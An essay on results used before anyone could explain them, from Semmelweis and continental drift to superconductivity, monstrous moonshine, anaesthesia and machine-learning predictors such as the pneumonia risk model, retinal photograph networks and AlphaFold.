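In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Many mothers died of childbed fever, an infection after birth, and far more died in the doctors' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant there in 1846, looked for a difference between the clinics that could explain this. The climate was the same in both, and the midwives' clinic was more crowded. The hospital admitted women to one or the other according to the day, so the two groups of patients should have been much alike, almost as if they had been assigned at random.

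In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis realised that students came straight from dissecting corpses to examining women, which the midwives did not do. He concluded that they carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and from the middle of May he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution. In April 18.3 per cent of the mothers in his clinic had died. In June 2.2 per cent died, and in July 1.2 per cent. Semmelweis published the longer record in 1861:

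| Period | Doctors' clinic | Midwives' clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births (9.9%) | 691 in 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1848, the first full year of washing | 45 in 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 in 3,319 (1.3%) |

Semmelweis did not persuade most obstetricians, and some of their reasons for doubting him were good. Carl Levy, who ran a maternity hospital in Copenhagen, thought that the tiny amount of matter under a student's fingernails could not kill anyone. He also pointed out that childbed fever came and went in epidemics, so a few good months proved little. Others heard secondhand that only corpses caused the disease, and they knew of outbreaks in hospitals where nobody did autopsies. Semmelweis had decided by the end of 1847 that matter from living patients could cause it too, but he waited 14 years to publish a full account and then called his critics murderers.

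Levy's objection about quantity would have been sound if the particles were an ordinary poison. But they contained bacteria, which multiply, so a trace is enough. Louis Pasteur identified the bacteria in 1879, 14 years after Semmelweis died in an asylum. Levy's objection also applies only to the explanation, not to the results in the table. By the end of 1848, a bad season could hardly explain why the gap between two neighbouring clinics had lasted for years and closed when one of them changed its routine. Washing was also easy to try, so a doctor who doubted the particle explanation could have done it anyway.

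### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small water reptile, are found only in southern Africa and eastern South America. Ice sheets of about the same age had left marks in South America, Africa, India and Australia, which makes more sense if those places once lay together near the South Pole.

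Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move but wrong about what moves them. He suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes them towards the equator and that the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun drags them west. The physicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces are far too weak, and that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth turning within about a year. Jeffreys also argued, correctly, that a continent could not plough through the solid rock of the ocean floor without breaking up.

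Wegener's measurements were a problem too. He thought old and new longitude readings showed Greenland moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, but the true figure is about two centimetres. In the 1929 edition of his book he wrote that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared". Newton could not give a cause for gravity either, but he had a law from which astronomers could calculate where the Moon and comets would be. Wegener had no such law, and his best estimate of Greenland's speed was several hundred times too high.

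Many of Wegener's opponents explained the matching fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. Wegener pointed out that this had no obvious mechanism either, since continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on the denser rock beneath. The historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that the missing mechanism was the main reason geologists rejected drift, since they have accepted other things before anyone could explain them.

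Most geologists came to accept continental drift in the 1960s, after magnetic surveys showed that new ocean floor forms at ridges and spreads outwards. The continents ride on moving plates rather than ploughing through the ocean floor, which answers Jeffreys's objection. Geologists accepted that the plates move long before they agreed on what drives them.

### How much a missing mechanism should count

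Asking for a mechanism also keeps out false claims. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, in which people seemed to sense events before they happened. Eight of the nine gave statistically significant results. Many psychologists still did not believe the effect was real, because nothing known in physics or biology would allow it. Other teams repeated some of the experiments and found no effect.

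Some arithmetic shows why the doubt was reasonable. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims in trials that detect 80 per cent of the true ones and wrongly pass 5 per cent of the false ones. If people have a good idea of how the claims could work, perhaps half are true. The trials then pass 400 true claims and 25 false ones, so 94 per cent of the claims that pass are true. If nobody can think of any way for the claims to work, perhaps only 10 are true. The trials then pass 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, so only about 14 per cent of the claims that pass are true.

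A second independent trial of each success would leave about 6 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones in the implausible group, and a third trial would remove nearly all the false ones. So a missing mechanism is a reason to ask for more evidence, and enough evidence can make up for it. Semmelweis probably had enough by the end of 1848. In 1929 Wegener had a strong case that the continents had once been joined, but he had no reliable measurement of them moving. It seems fair that geologists wanted one, though it was less fair to treat the question as closed.

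### What a computer learned about asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. The most accurate programs were neural networks, which are opaque. On one set of patients, the best network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature of the patient, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

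Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying of pneumonia. This alarmed the team, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana recalls that the doctors said the rule probably reflected a true pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

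Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, but only as long as they got intensive care. About 11 per cent of the patients in one of the project's datasets died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia would kill 20 in 100 asthmatics at home and that intensive care cuts this to 5. A program trained on records showing only the 5 deaths would rate asthmatics as safer than average and advise sending them home, where 20 would die. Testing the program on held-back patients cannot reveal the mistake, because the asthmatics among them also got intensive care.

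The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing. They knew ways to correct it for asthma, such as removing that feature and retraining, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and the network would now classify them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, where anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive. Logistic regression was less accurate, and the network might have saved patients whom the simpler method missed, but nobody had a way to find the network's other mistakes before they harmed someone.

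Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues tried a method that is readable and accurate. It draws a separate curve for each feature, showing how much that feature adds to the risk, and includes a few charts for pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods they compared it with. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. It rated patients as safer if their blood urea hadn't been measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. An expert can see these effects in the curves and redraw the curves to correct them.

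Even when rules are readable, though, someone has to notice that a rule looks wrong, and everyone could miss a harmful rule that sounds plausible. The team also couldn't work out the right weight for asthma from the data, since few of the asthmatics had gone without intensive care, so they had to rely on what doctors already knew.

Recent models can also do well for the wrong reasons. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested leading AI models on medical questions that come with an image. On a set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 got about 81 per cent right. Without the images it still got about 68 per cent right, although guessing among the five answers would give 20. Some of those questions can be answered from the written case alone, but GPT-5 also got over a third right without the image on 175 questions that a clinician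 had picked because they need it. It may have remembered the questions from its training or picked up clues from the wording of the answers. When the researchers swapped in an image that fitted one of the wrong answers, accuracy fell steeply. A hospital that took the original score as a measure of how well a model reads scans would be making the same mistake as someone who took the asthma rule as medical advice.

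### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) compares using an unexplained result to borrowing money, because people get the benefit at once and put off working out why it works. They may find the explanation quickly, after a century, or never. Zittrain thinks using such results is often worthwhile, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries about how many unexplained results people now get from machine learning, and especially about what happens when those results interact.

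His example is drugs. Each drug may have passed its own trials, but those don't show how it acts alongside the others. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty make 190 pairs and over a million combinations. Nobody can run that many trials, so doctors learn about many bad combinations only after patients have taken them. Explanations reduce the need for trials. For example, because doctors know that aspirin weakens clotting, they can expect it to be risky with another drug that does the same, without a trial of every such pair.

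Zittrain expects similar trouble among computer systems that use one another's outputs. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book about flies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's. The rival's program set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's, probably because the rival had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Together they raised the price by about 27 per cent in each round, so a $40 book would pass $1.7 million after 45 rounds. Each rule made sense alone. If two rules this simple can go wrong together, the results of combining opaque models should be even harder to foresee, though we can't tell from this example how often such combinations will fail.

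He also worries that people can exploit the gaps in a system that nobody understands. MIT students, for example, invisibly altered a photograph of a cat so that Google's software labelled it guacamole. And he worries that companies, which hold much of the data and many of the models, may be satisfied with answers that work, so the academics who most want to explain those answers may never see the data or the models.

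The comparison with financial debt is limited because a borrower knows how much she owes, while nobody can say in advance what problems an unexplained result will cause, or whether an explanation exists. Zittrain mentions David Weinberger's suggestion that some relationships in nature may be predictable but too complicated for any theory people could understand. In that case no amount of research would produce an explanation, and people could only keep checking whether the result still holds as conditions change.

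Zittrain proposes a balance sheet that records where people use unexplained answers, so that researchers can start with the riskiest. He also wants academics to have access to the hidden data and algorithms that the public depends on. A record is only useful if someone consults it. The Admiralty's files recorded the change from lemons to limes, but nobody searched them for the reason Nares's men fell ill until about forty years after his expedition.

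## How explanations are found later

Researchers worked out what was wrong with the Admiralty's limes only after a study of a different disease gave them an animal to test foods on. Explanations often come from research on another problem, and some need ideas that nobody had when the result first appeared.

### A machine that led to a theory

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. Engineers understood this, but they did not know how much work a given amount of coal could yield. The early engines turned only about 0.5 per cent of the heat into work. In the 1760s James Watt noticed that the engine wasted most of its steam reheating the cylinder after each cold jet, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Even then, nobody knew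 how much further an engine could improve, or whether another vapour would work better than steam.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took up both questions in a short book in 1824. He ignored pistons and valves and asked what all such engines have in common. Each takes heat from something hot and gives off heat to something colder, and Carnot compared this to water falling over a waterwheel. He then imagined a perfect engine that could also run backwards, using work to lift the same heat from the cold body to the hot one. With invented numbers, his argument goes like this:

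- The reversible engine gets 20 units of work from 100 units of heat. Run backwards, it needs 20 units of work to lift the 100 units of heat back up.
- Suppose somebody builds an engine that gets 30 units of work from the same 100 units of heat.
- Join the two. The new engine produces 30 units of work, and 20 of these drive the reversible engine backwards, which returns all the heat to where it started. That leaves 10 units of work that came from nothing.

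Carnot assumed that perpetual motion is impossible and concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. His argument doesn't rely on any property of steam, so using a different vapour cannot raise the limit, which depends only on those temperatures.

Carnot was right about this, but he had assumed that heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work can turn into heat, and physicists came to accept that an engine uses up some of the heat it takes in. In that case, the new engine would pass only 70 units of heat to the cold body, while the reversible engine running backwards would take 80 units out of it. The 10 extra units of work would come from the cold body's heat rather than from nothing, so Carnot's reason fails. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin)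 in 1851 kept Carnot's conclusion by adding a new assumption, the second law of thermodynamics. In Thomson's version, no machine can run just by drawing heat from a single body and turning all of it into work.

The corrected theory gives the limit as a formula:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Both temperatures are measured in kelvins, from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), the limit on efficiency is about 21 per cent. With steam at 200 °C and the same condenser, it is about 38 per cent, which helps to explain why engines that used hotter steam at high pressure did better. The same theory applies to machines that didn't exist in 1824, such as diesel engines.

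### Superconductivity

Carnot needed little physics that Newcomen did not have, but no physics known when superconductivity was discovered could have explained it. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes and his collaborators in the Netherlands cooled a mercury wire to about 4 kelvins and watched its electrical resistance fall to zero, as Quanta Magazine's *High-Temperature Superconductivity Understood at Last* (2022) recounts. Einstein, Bohr and Lev Landau all proposed explanations, and *Failed theories of superconductivity* (2010) describes how these and others failed. Superconductivity is a large-scale quantum effect, and *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919-1922* notes that nothing close to the modern explanation was possible before quantum mechanics.

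In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor also expels magnetic fields. Physicists then produced several theories that described superconductors well without explaining what the electrons were doing. In 1934 Cornelius Gorter and Hendrik Casimir treated the electrons as a mixture of an ordinary fluid and a resistance-free one, with the resistance-free share growing as the metal cools. In 1935 the brothers Fritz and Heinz London wrote equations in which a magnetic field fades away within a thin surface layer, whose thickness they could calculate. In 1950 Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau described the superconducting state by a quantity that can vary from place to place, which let them deal with boundaries between superconducting and normal metal. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity* traces two lengths to their theory, the Londons' depth and a second that measures how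 quickly superconductivity can change from one place to another.

In 1950, two American groups compared samples of mercury made from heavier and lighter atoms. Mercury with an average atomic mass of 199.5 became superconducting at 4.185 K, and mercury with an average mass of 203.4 at 4.146 K. The extra mass is in the atomic nuclei, so it hardly affects the electrons, but it makes the atoms vibrate more slowly. The vibrations were therefore probably involved in superconductivity.

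John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and John Robert Schrieffer published the explanation of superconductivity in 1957. Electrons repel each other, but a metal also contains positively charged atoms. A passing electron pulls nearby atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and slow to spring back, so for a moment they leave a patch of extra positive charge, which attracts another electron. At low temperatures this can bind two electrons into a "Cooper pair". Unlike single electrons, huge numbers of these pairs can share one quantum state. An impurity can slow a pair only by knocking it out of the shared state, which takes a minimum amount of energy that a very cold metal cannot supply, so the current flows without resistance.

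According to *myPhysmatics* (2025), Bardeen was sceptical at first when Cooper, his postdoctoral fellow, suggested that pairs were responsible. The pairs are weakly bound and so large that they overlap, and it was not clear that many of them could survive together. Once the three had shown that they could, their theory accounted for the effect of atomic mass and the expulsion of magnetic fields. It also explained why metals superconduct only near absolute zero, since heat breaks up the pairs. In 1959 Lev Gor'kov derived Ginzburg and Landau's theory from the new one, which explained why the older theory had worked. Another test came in 1961, when experimenters found that the magnetic field trapped in superconducting rings came in steps half the size that single electrons would give, as expected if the current consists of pairs.

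The 1957 theory of superconductivity is still not quite complete. *Scientists Capture Superconductivity’s ‘Dancing Pairs’ for First Time* (Simons Foundation, April 2026) reported an experiment on atoms that pair up much as electrons do. The position of each pair depended on the positions of other pairs, which the theory does not predict. Tarik Yefsah, who led the experiments, said that something is "qualitatively missing" from the theory. This gap doesn't undermine the theory's account of why pairs form.

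### A coincidence between two numbers

Mathematicians sometimes have only a coincidence to guide them to an explanation. A square has eight symmetries, which are the ways to turn or flip it that leave it looking the same, including not moving it at all. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The Monster is a group with about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries, the largest of 26 exceptional groups that belong to no regular family. A square's symmetries can act in two dimensions, but the Monster's need at least 196,883.

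The j-function comes from the theory of elliptic curves, which has no obvious connection with the Monster. Mathematicians write it as a series that begins

1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + 864,299,970q³ + …

In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, and in November he sent the equation to the mathematician John Thompson. As *A short introduction to Monstrous Moonshine* (2019) recalls, most people thought it a coincidence. But the Monster can also act on spaces of 21,296,876 and 842,609,326 dimensions, and trivially on a space of one dimension, where nothing moves. Thompson found that

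21,493,760 = 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876

864,299,970 = 2 × 1 + 2 × 196,883 + 21,296,876 + 842,609,326

Any whole number is a sum of these if enough 1s are allowed, but a number of about 21 million picked at random would usually need tens of thousands of 1s, and Thompson needed only one.

Stronger evidence came from single symmetries. One symmetry in the Monster that undoes itself when repeated, as a reflection does, leaves 100,627 independent directions of the large space unchanged and reverses 96,256, a difference of 4,371. Adding 1 for the one-dimensional space gives 4,372, which appears in the series for another function from number theory. John Conway found many such matches in a book by Carl Jacobi about 150 years old, and *Monstrous moonshine and the classification of CFT* quotes him calling it "one of the most exciting moments in my life". He and Simon Norton conjectured that every symmetry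 of the Monster gives a function of this special kind. They called this "monstrous moonshine", after the slang for something unreal.

The central question, as Gannon puts it in *Monstrous Moonshine*, is what the j-function has to do with the Monster. The answer is a structure that Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman built in the 1980s, using ideas that physicists also use in string theory. It is an infinite-dimensional space arranged in layers. The dimensions of the layers are the coefficients of the j-function (apart from the 744), and the structure's symmetries form the Monster. The layer with 196,884 dimensions splits into a part with 196,883, which the Monster mixes together, and a single direction that every symmetry leaves unchanged, which accounts for McKay's 1.

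Richard Borcherds used this structure to prove Conway and Norton's conjecture in 1992. He showed that the series from the Monster and the functions from number theory obey the same rules, under which the first few coefficients determine all the rest, and then checked that the first few agree. This establishes the match completely, but the final check doesn't explain why the functions should be of the special kind. *An Overview of Penumbral Moonshine* (2021) still calls that "the most mysterious aspect of monstrous moonshine". *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (November 2026) presented a computer-checked proof that the layered structure has the right sizes and that its symmetries are the Monster. This makes the theorem more secure but doesn't explain why the functions are of the special kind.

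### General anaesthesia

Surgeons have operated on unconscious patients since William Morton's public demonstration with ether in 1846. More than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, and nobody can fully explain why it works.

The first serious clue was a regularity similar to Balmer's. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. Laughing gas dissolves in oil about 160 times less readily than halothane, a later anaesthetic, and its dose is about 140 times higher. The outer membranes of nerve cells are fatty, so for decades many researchers thought anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the membrane and disturbing it. *General Anesthetics* describes one version of this idea, in which bulky molecules make the membrane swell.

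However, some drugs come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in oil. One form of the anaesthetic etomidate is more than ten times as strong as the other in tadpoles. The two forms should affect a fatty membrane almost equally, but one can fit a protein better than the other. Researchers therefore turned to proteins that let charged particles through the membrane. They found several that anaesthetics affect, and *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that it is still unclear which of them matter most. Different anaesthetics act on different proteins, so knowing each drug's target does not explain why they all cause unconsciousness.

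Researchers have therefore recently looked for effects on the whole brain that the drugs share. Cockerill (2026), in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover*, describes a study led by the neuroscientist Andrea Luppi that compared brain activity with and without anaesthesia in humans, macaques, marmosets, mice, zebrafish and roundworms. The drugs differed from species to species, but in all six, brain regions became less coordinated and past activity predicted later activity less well. Two anaesthesiologists who were not involved, George Mashour and Zirui Huang, see this as support for a "final common pathway" in which the brain breaks up into parts that no longer work together, rather than switching off.

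This could be a side effect of unconsciousness rather than its cause. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration* provides somewhat better evidence for a causal role. When researchers woke anaesthetised macaques by stimulating a region deep in the brain, the loss of integration also reversed. As of late 2026, nobody has shown in detail how drugs that act on different proteins all break up the brain's activity, or why that should end consciousness.

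### High-temperature superconductors

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller at IBM found superconductivity at about 30 K in a cuprate, a crystal with sheets of copper and oxygen. Other cuprates have since reached 135 K. Vibrating atoms should bind electrons too weakly for superconductivity at that temperature, and Physics Today's *Cuprate superconductivity mechanism may be coming into focus* adds that cuprates are mostly insensitive to changes in the vibrations. Sensitivity to such changes had pointed towards vibrations as the explanation for mercury, so this result counted against the same explanation for cuprates.

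Within months Philip Anderson suggested a different glue, called superexchange. An electron has lower energy if it can hop between atoms. Two electrons can share the same atoms if their spins, which make them act like tiny magnets, point in opposite directions. So electrons with opposite spins lower their energy by staying close together, which works like an attraction.

In 2022 a group led by Séamus Davis tested the idea in a cuprate whose layers are naturally wavy, which makes hopping harder in some places than others. Across one crystal, they mapped the energy an electron needs to hop and the density of pairs. There were fewer pairs where hopping took more energy, and the relation was close to a prediction published the year before. Hopping and pairing could still vary together for some other reason, though Quanta Magazine's headline called the problem "understood at last". Ali Yazdani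 of Princeton, who has developed similar techniques, said, "If it's finished, let's increase Tc." He wanted to see someone use the theory to make a better superconductor, one with a higher Tc, the temperature at which superconductivity begins.

Other physicists consider the question open. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools. One holds that magnetic fluctuations bind the electrons, as vibrations do in mercury. But the electrons produce these fluctuations, which should therefore weaken as more electrons pair up. Another derives pairing from repulsion alone, though its picture is clear only when the repulsion is weak, which it is not in cuprates. The third follows Anderson.

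Bathinda's main test for any theory comes from measurements of ordinary resistance. Part of a cuprate's resistance grows in direct proportion to temperature. On one side of the range of compositions, the larger this part is, the higher the temperature at which superconductivity begins, and this part and superconductivity vanish at the same composition. Bathinda judges that neither superexchange nor pairing from repulsion, as physicists now formulate them, can account for this.

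In July 2026, Royal Holloway's *Untangling the dynamics of superconducting pairs* (2026) still called the mechanism in cuprates an open question. In October, the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (2026) reported that a competing state of matter holds superconductivity back. A week later, Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026), a Dutch trade report, said that researchers had identified the mechanism, though so far in only one family of materials. This may be the answer, but after the 2022 headline it seems wise to wait until the explanation covers other families or leads to a better material.

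### How long it takes

| Result | Found | Explained | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's gravitation | 1687 | 1915 | 228 |
| Steam engine | 1712 | 1824, corrected 1850 | 112 |
| General anaesthesia | 1846 | not yet | 180 so far |
| Balmer's formula | 1885 | 1913 | 28 |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 | 72 |
| Superconductivity in metals | 1911 | 1957 | 46 |
| McKay's equation | 1978 | 1992 | 14 |
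| High-temperature superconductivity | 1986 | not yet in full | 40 so far |

The dates are less definite than they look because some of the explanations are incomplete. Bohr's explanation of Balmer's formula rested on unexplained assumptions, and part of moonshine is still not understood. The average gap between result and explanation is also a poor guide to other results, because these cases are famous, most of them partly for having been explained.

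Suppose scientists found 100 unexplained results in 1900. They explained 30 after about 40 years each, another 20 are still in use but unexplained, and people forgot the other 50 when something better replaced them. A historian who collects only stories of explanation will find the 30 and conclude that explanations take about 40 years. One who also counts the unexplained results still in use will find that 30 out of 50 have an explanation. The true figure is 30 out of 100, but the forgotten results are easy to miss because hardly anyone writes about, for example, a drug that doctors stopped prescribing before anyone knew how it worked.

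Recent results also distort a list of explained cases, because they get onto it only if someone explained them quickly. A result found in 1986, for example, cannot yet have a gap of more than 40 years between discovery and explanation. In the other direction, the list tends to leave out the fastest explanations, because a result that somebody explains within a month never gets a reputation as a puzzle.

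The physicist Laura Greene, quoted in *myPhysmatics*, said she was not worried that high-temperature superconductivity remained unexplained after 20 years, because "some very smart people" had needed almost 50 to explain the ordinary kind. Her patience may have been justified, but a single earlier success shows only that a long wait can end in an explanation, not that this one will.

### What helped

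In several of these cases, an intermediate finding helped researchers get from the result to its explanation. The mercury experiments of 1950 did not explain superconductivity, but they gave theorists reason to study the vibrations of atoms. Thompson could extend McKay's equation because mathematicians had already calculated the dimensions of the spaces on which the Monster could act, although nobody had yet constructed the Monster itself.

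Better instruments made some of these measurements possible. Older tests of cuprates, such as measuring resistance, averaged over trillions of electrons. Davis's group used a microscope that moves a fine metal tip over a surface and measures the electrons that jump across the gap between them. They replaced the metal tip with a superconducting one, so that pairs of electrons jumped instead of single ones, and could then map the pairs around individual atoms. In the anaesthesia study, the zebrafish and roundworms were genetically altered so that their nerve cells lit up when firing.

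It is harder to tell how much rewards helped. Andrew Ogg noticed in 1975 that the 15 primes that divide the size of the Monster are exactly those with a certain property in the theory of elliptic curves, and *Moonshine* (2014) records that he offered a bottle of Jack Daniels for an explanation. Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998, and Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize in 1972, but prizes like these come after the work, and Bardeen already had a Nobel Prize for the transistor when he explained superconductivity. It probably mattered more that he had a post where he could work on the problem for years. He had left Bell Labs for the University of Illinois in 1951, and he worked there with a postdoctoral fellow and a graduate student. Carnot published his book at his own expense and died in 1832, two years before Émile Clapeyron redrew its argument as graphs and other people began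 to use it.

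## Machine-learning results in the natural sciences that lack an explanation

McKay had to notice that 196,884 is one more than 196,883 before anyone could look for a reason, but a trained model can use a regularity that no person has noticed. Researchers may have a prediction that works without even knowing which feature of the data it depends on.

Early discovery programs such as BACON searched measurements for a formula, which a physicist could read and think about. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues point out in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that the most visible recent successes are accurate predictors that give no formula. They think the field has moved through the history of physics in reverse, from laws like Kepler's to something like the Mayan calendar, which forecast eclipses without a theory of gravity. They attribute this to the goals people have chosen rather than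 to the nature of AI.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

A photograph of the back of the eye shows the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists cannot tell from it whether the patient is a man or a woman. When researchers tested them, they did no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. At Google, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, built a model that can. They published it in a journal the following year. Their procedure was typical:

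1. They collected about 1.8 million photographs from 284,335 patients, together with facts such as each patient's sex and age.
2. They took a neural network, a long calculation that turns the brightness of each pixel into an answer, here the chance that the eye belongs to a man. It had 22 million adjustable numbers. These started at random, so the first answers were guesses.
3. Suppose the network gave 0.7 for a woman's eye. The training procedure worked out, for each of the 22 million numbers, whether raising or lowering it slightly would bring the 0.7 closer to 0, and shifted it that way. It did this for photograph after photograph.
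4. They stopped when the network no longer improved on a small set of photographs kept out of the training, because a network of this size can start to memorise its examples.
5. They tested it on 13,025 patients it had never met.

Nobody told the network what to look for, and it never produced a statement about eyes. But on the same scale as the pneumonia programs, where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.97 on the new patients. It did much less well on some other facts about the patients:

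| Prediction | Typical error | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. It scored 0.70 using the photograph alone, compared with 0.72 for a standard risk calculator. The comparison is rough because only 150 of the test patients had such an event.

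To find out what the networks were using, the team mapped the parts of a photograph that contributed most to an answer. When the networks predicted sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks, so the more accurate network may have relied on something else. Even a reliable map shows only where the cue is, and an ophthalmologist who looks at the disc still can't see what differs between men and women.

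Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, therefore treated such maps as a source of guesses. They trained their own network, listed every feature it might be using, measured these features in 100 new photographs, and tested the most promising ones again on another 400. The second test was needed because about one in 20 useless features can be expected to pass the usual statistical standard by luck. A few differences held up in the second test. Men's retinas were slightly darker around the optic disc, and their blood vessels branched more.

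The differences were small. The largest was in the number of points where vessels join, and a random man would exceed a random woman on that measure only about 58 per cent of the time. Together, the five surviving differences would give a score of about 0.65 if they were independent, which they are not, since a retina with more branches also has more joins. It would take about a hundred independent differences of this size to reach 0.97. A network may be able to succeed where doctors fail by adding up many cues that are each too weak for a person to notice, but nobody has shown that the retina network works this way.

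A Japanese group did better by starting from features that eye doctors already measure. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, women's retinas had more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Combining such measurements gave a score of about 0.78 in young adults. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that a second network did much worse when disease had damaged the fovea, which suggests that part of the cue is there. Most of the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 remains unexplained.

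### Recorded race from X-rays

A program that predicts a patient's sex from an image of the eye does little harm, because sex is already on the record. Predicting race is more worrying. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and on X-rays from several hospitals the networks achieved an area under the ROC curve (AUC) between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists cannot do this. If a program meant to find disease also picks up race, it could make more mistakes with one group, and a doctor looking at the same image could not see why.

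The team tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases predicted it with a score of 0.61, neither much better than guessing. The networks still did well when the team blurred the images, or removed everything except the fine detail, until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays. Covering the regions that seemed most important lowered the score, but no single region accounted for the networks' performance.

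*An investigation into the causes of race bias* later examined magnetic resonance images of the heart. Networks predicted race very accurately from whole images, and nearly as well after the researchers had removed the heart, but did worse on images cropped tightly around it. The cue therefore lay mostly outside the heart. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the predictions pointed to fat under the skin and flaws in the images.

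*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested neural networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, including at a second hospital. Race was harder to predict, and the predictions transferred poorly. The researchers concluded that the networks were detecting other features that were correlated with race in a particular set of patients. For example, if Black patients at one hospital have high blood pressure more often than white patients, a network could learn to guess race from the thickened heart muscle that high blood pressure causes. This would fail at a hospital without that difference.

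This is a good explanation of the ultrasound result, but it doesn't obviously apply to X-rays, where the networks did work across hospitals and the most likely proxies for race predicted it poorly. Nobody has yet fully explained what cue the networks use in X-rays.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, its second version was far more accurate than its rivals, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Experimenters had worked out about 200,000 structures by then. AlphaFold's database now holds predictions for more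 than 214 million proteins.

Biologists understand part of why AlphaFold 2 works. It compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes along with a change in the other, so amino acids that tend to change together are probably close. Biologists were using this clue before AlphaFold, but they can't explain how the network turns such clues into a nearly exact shape.

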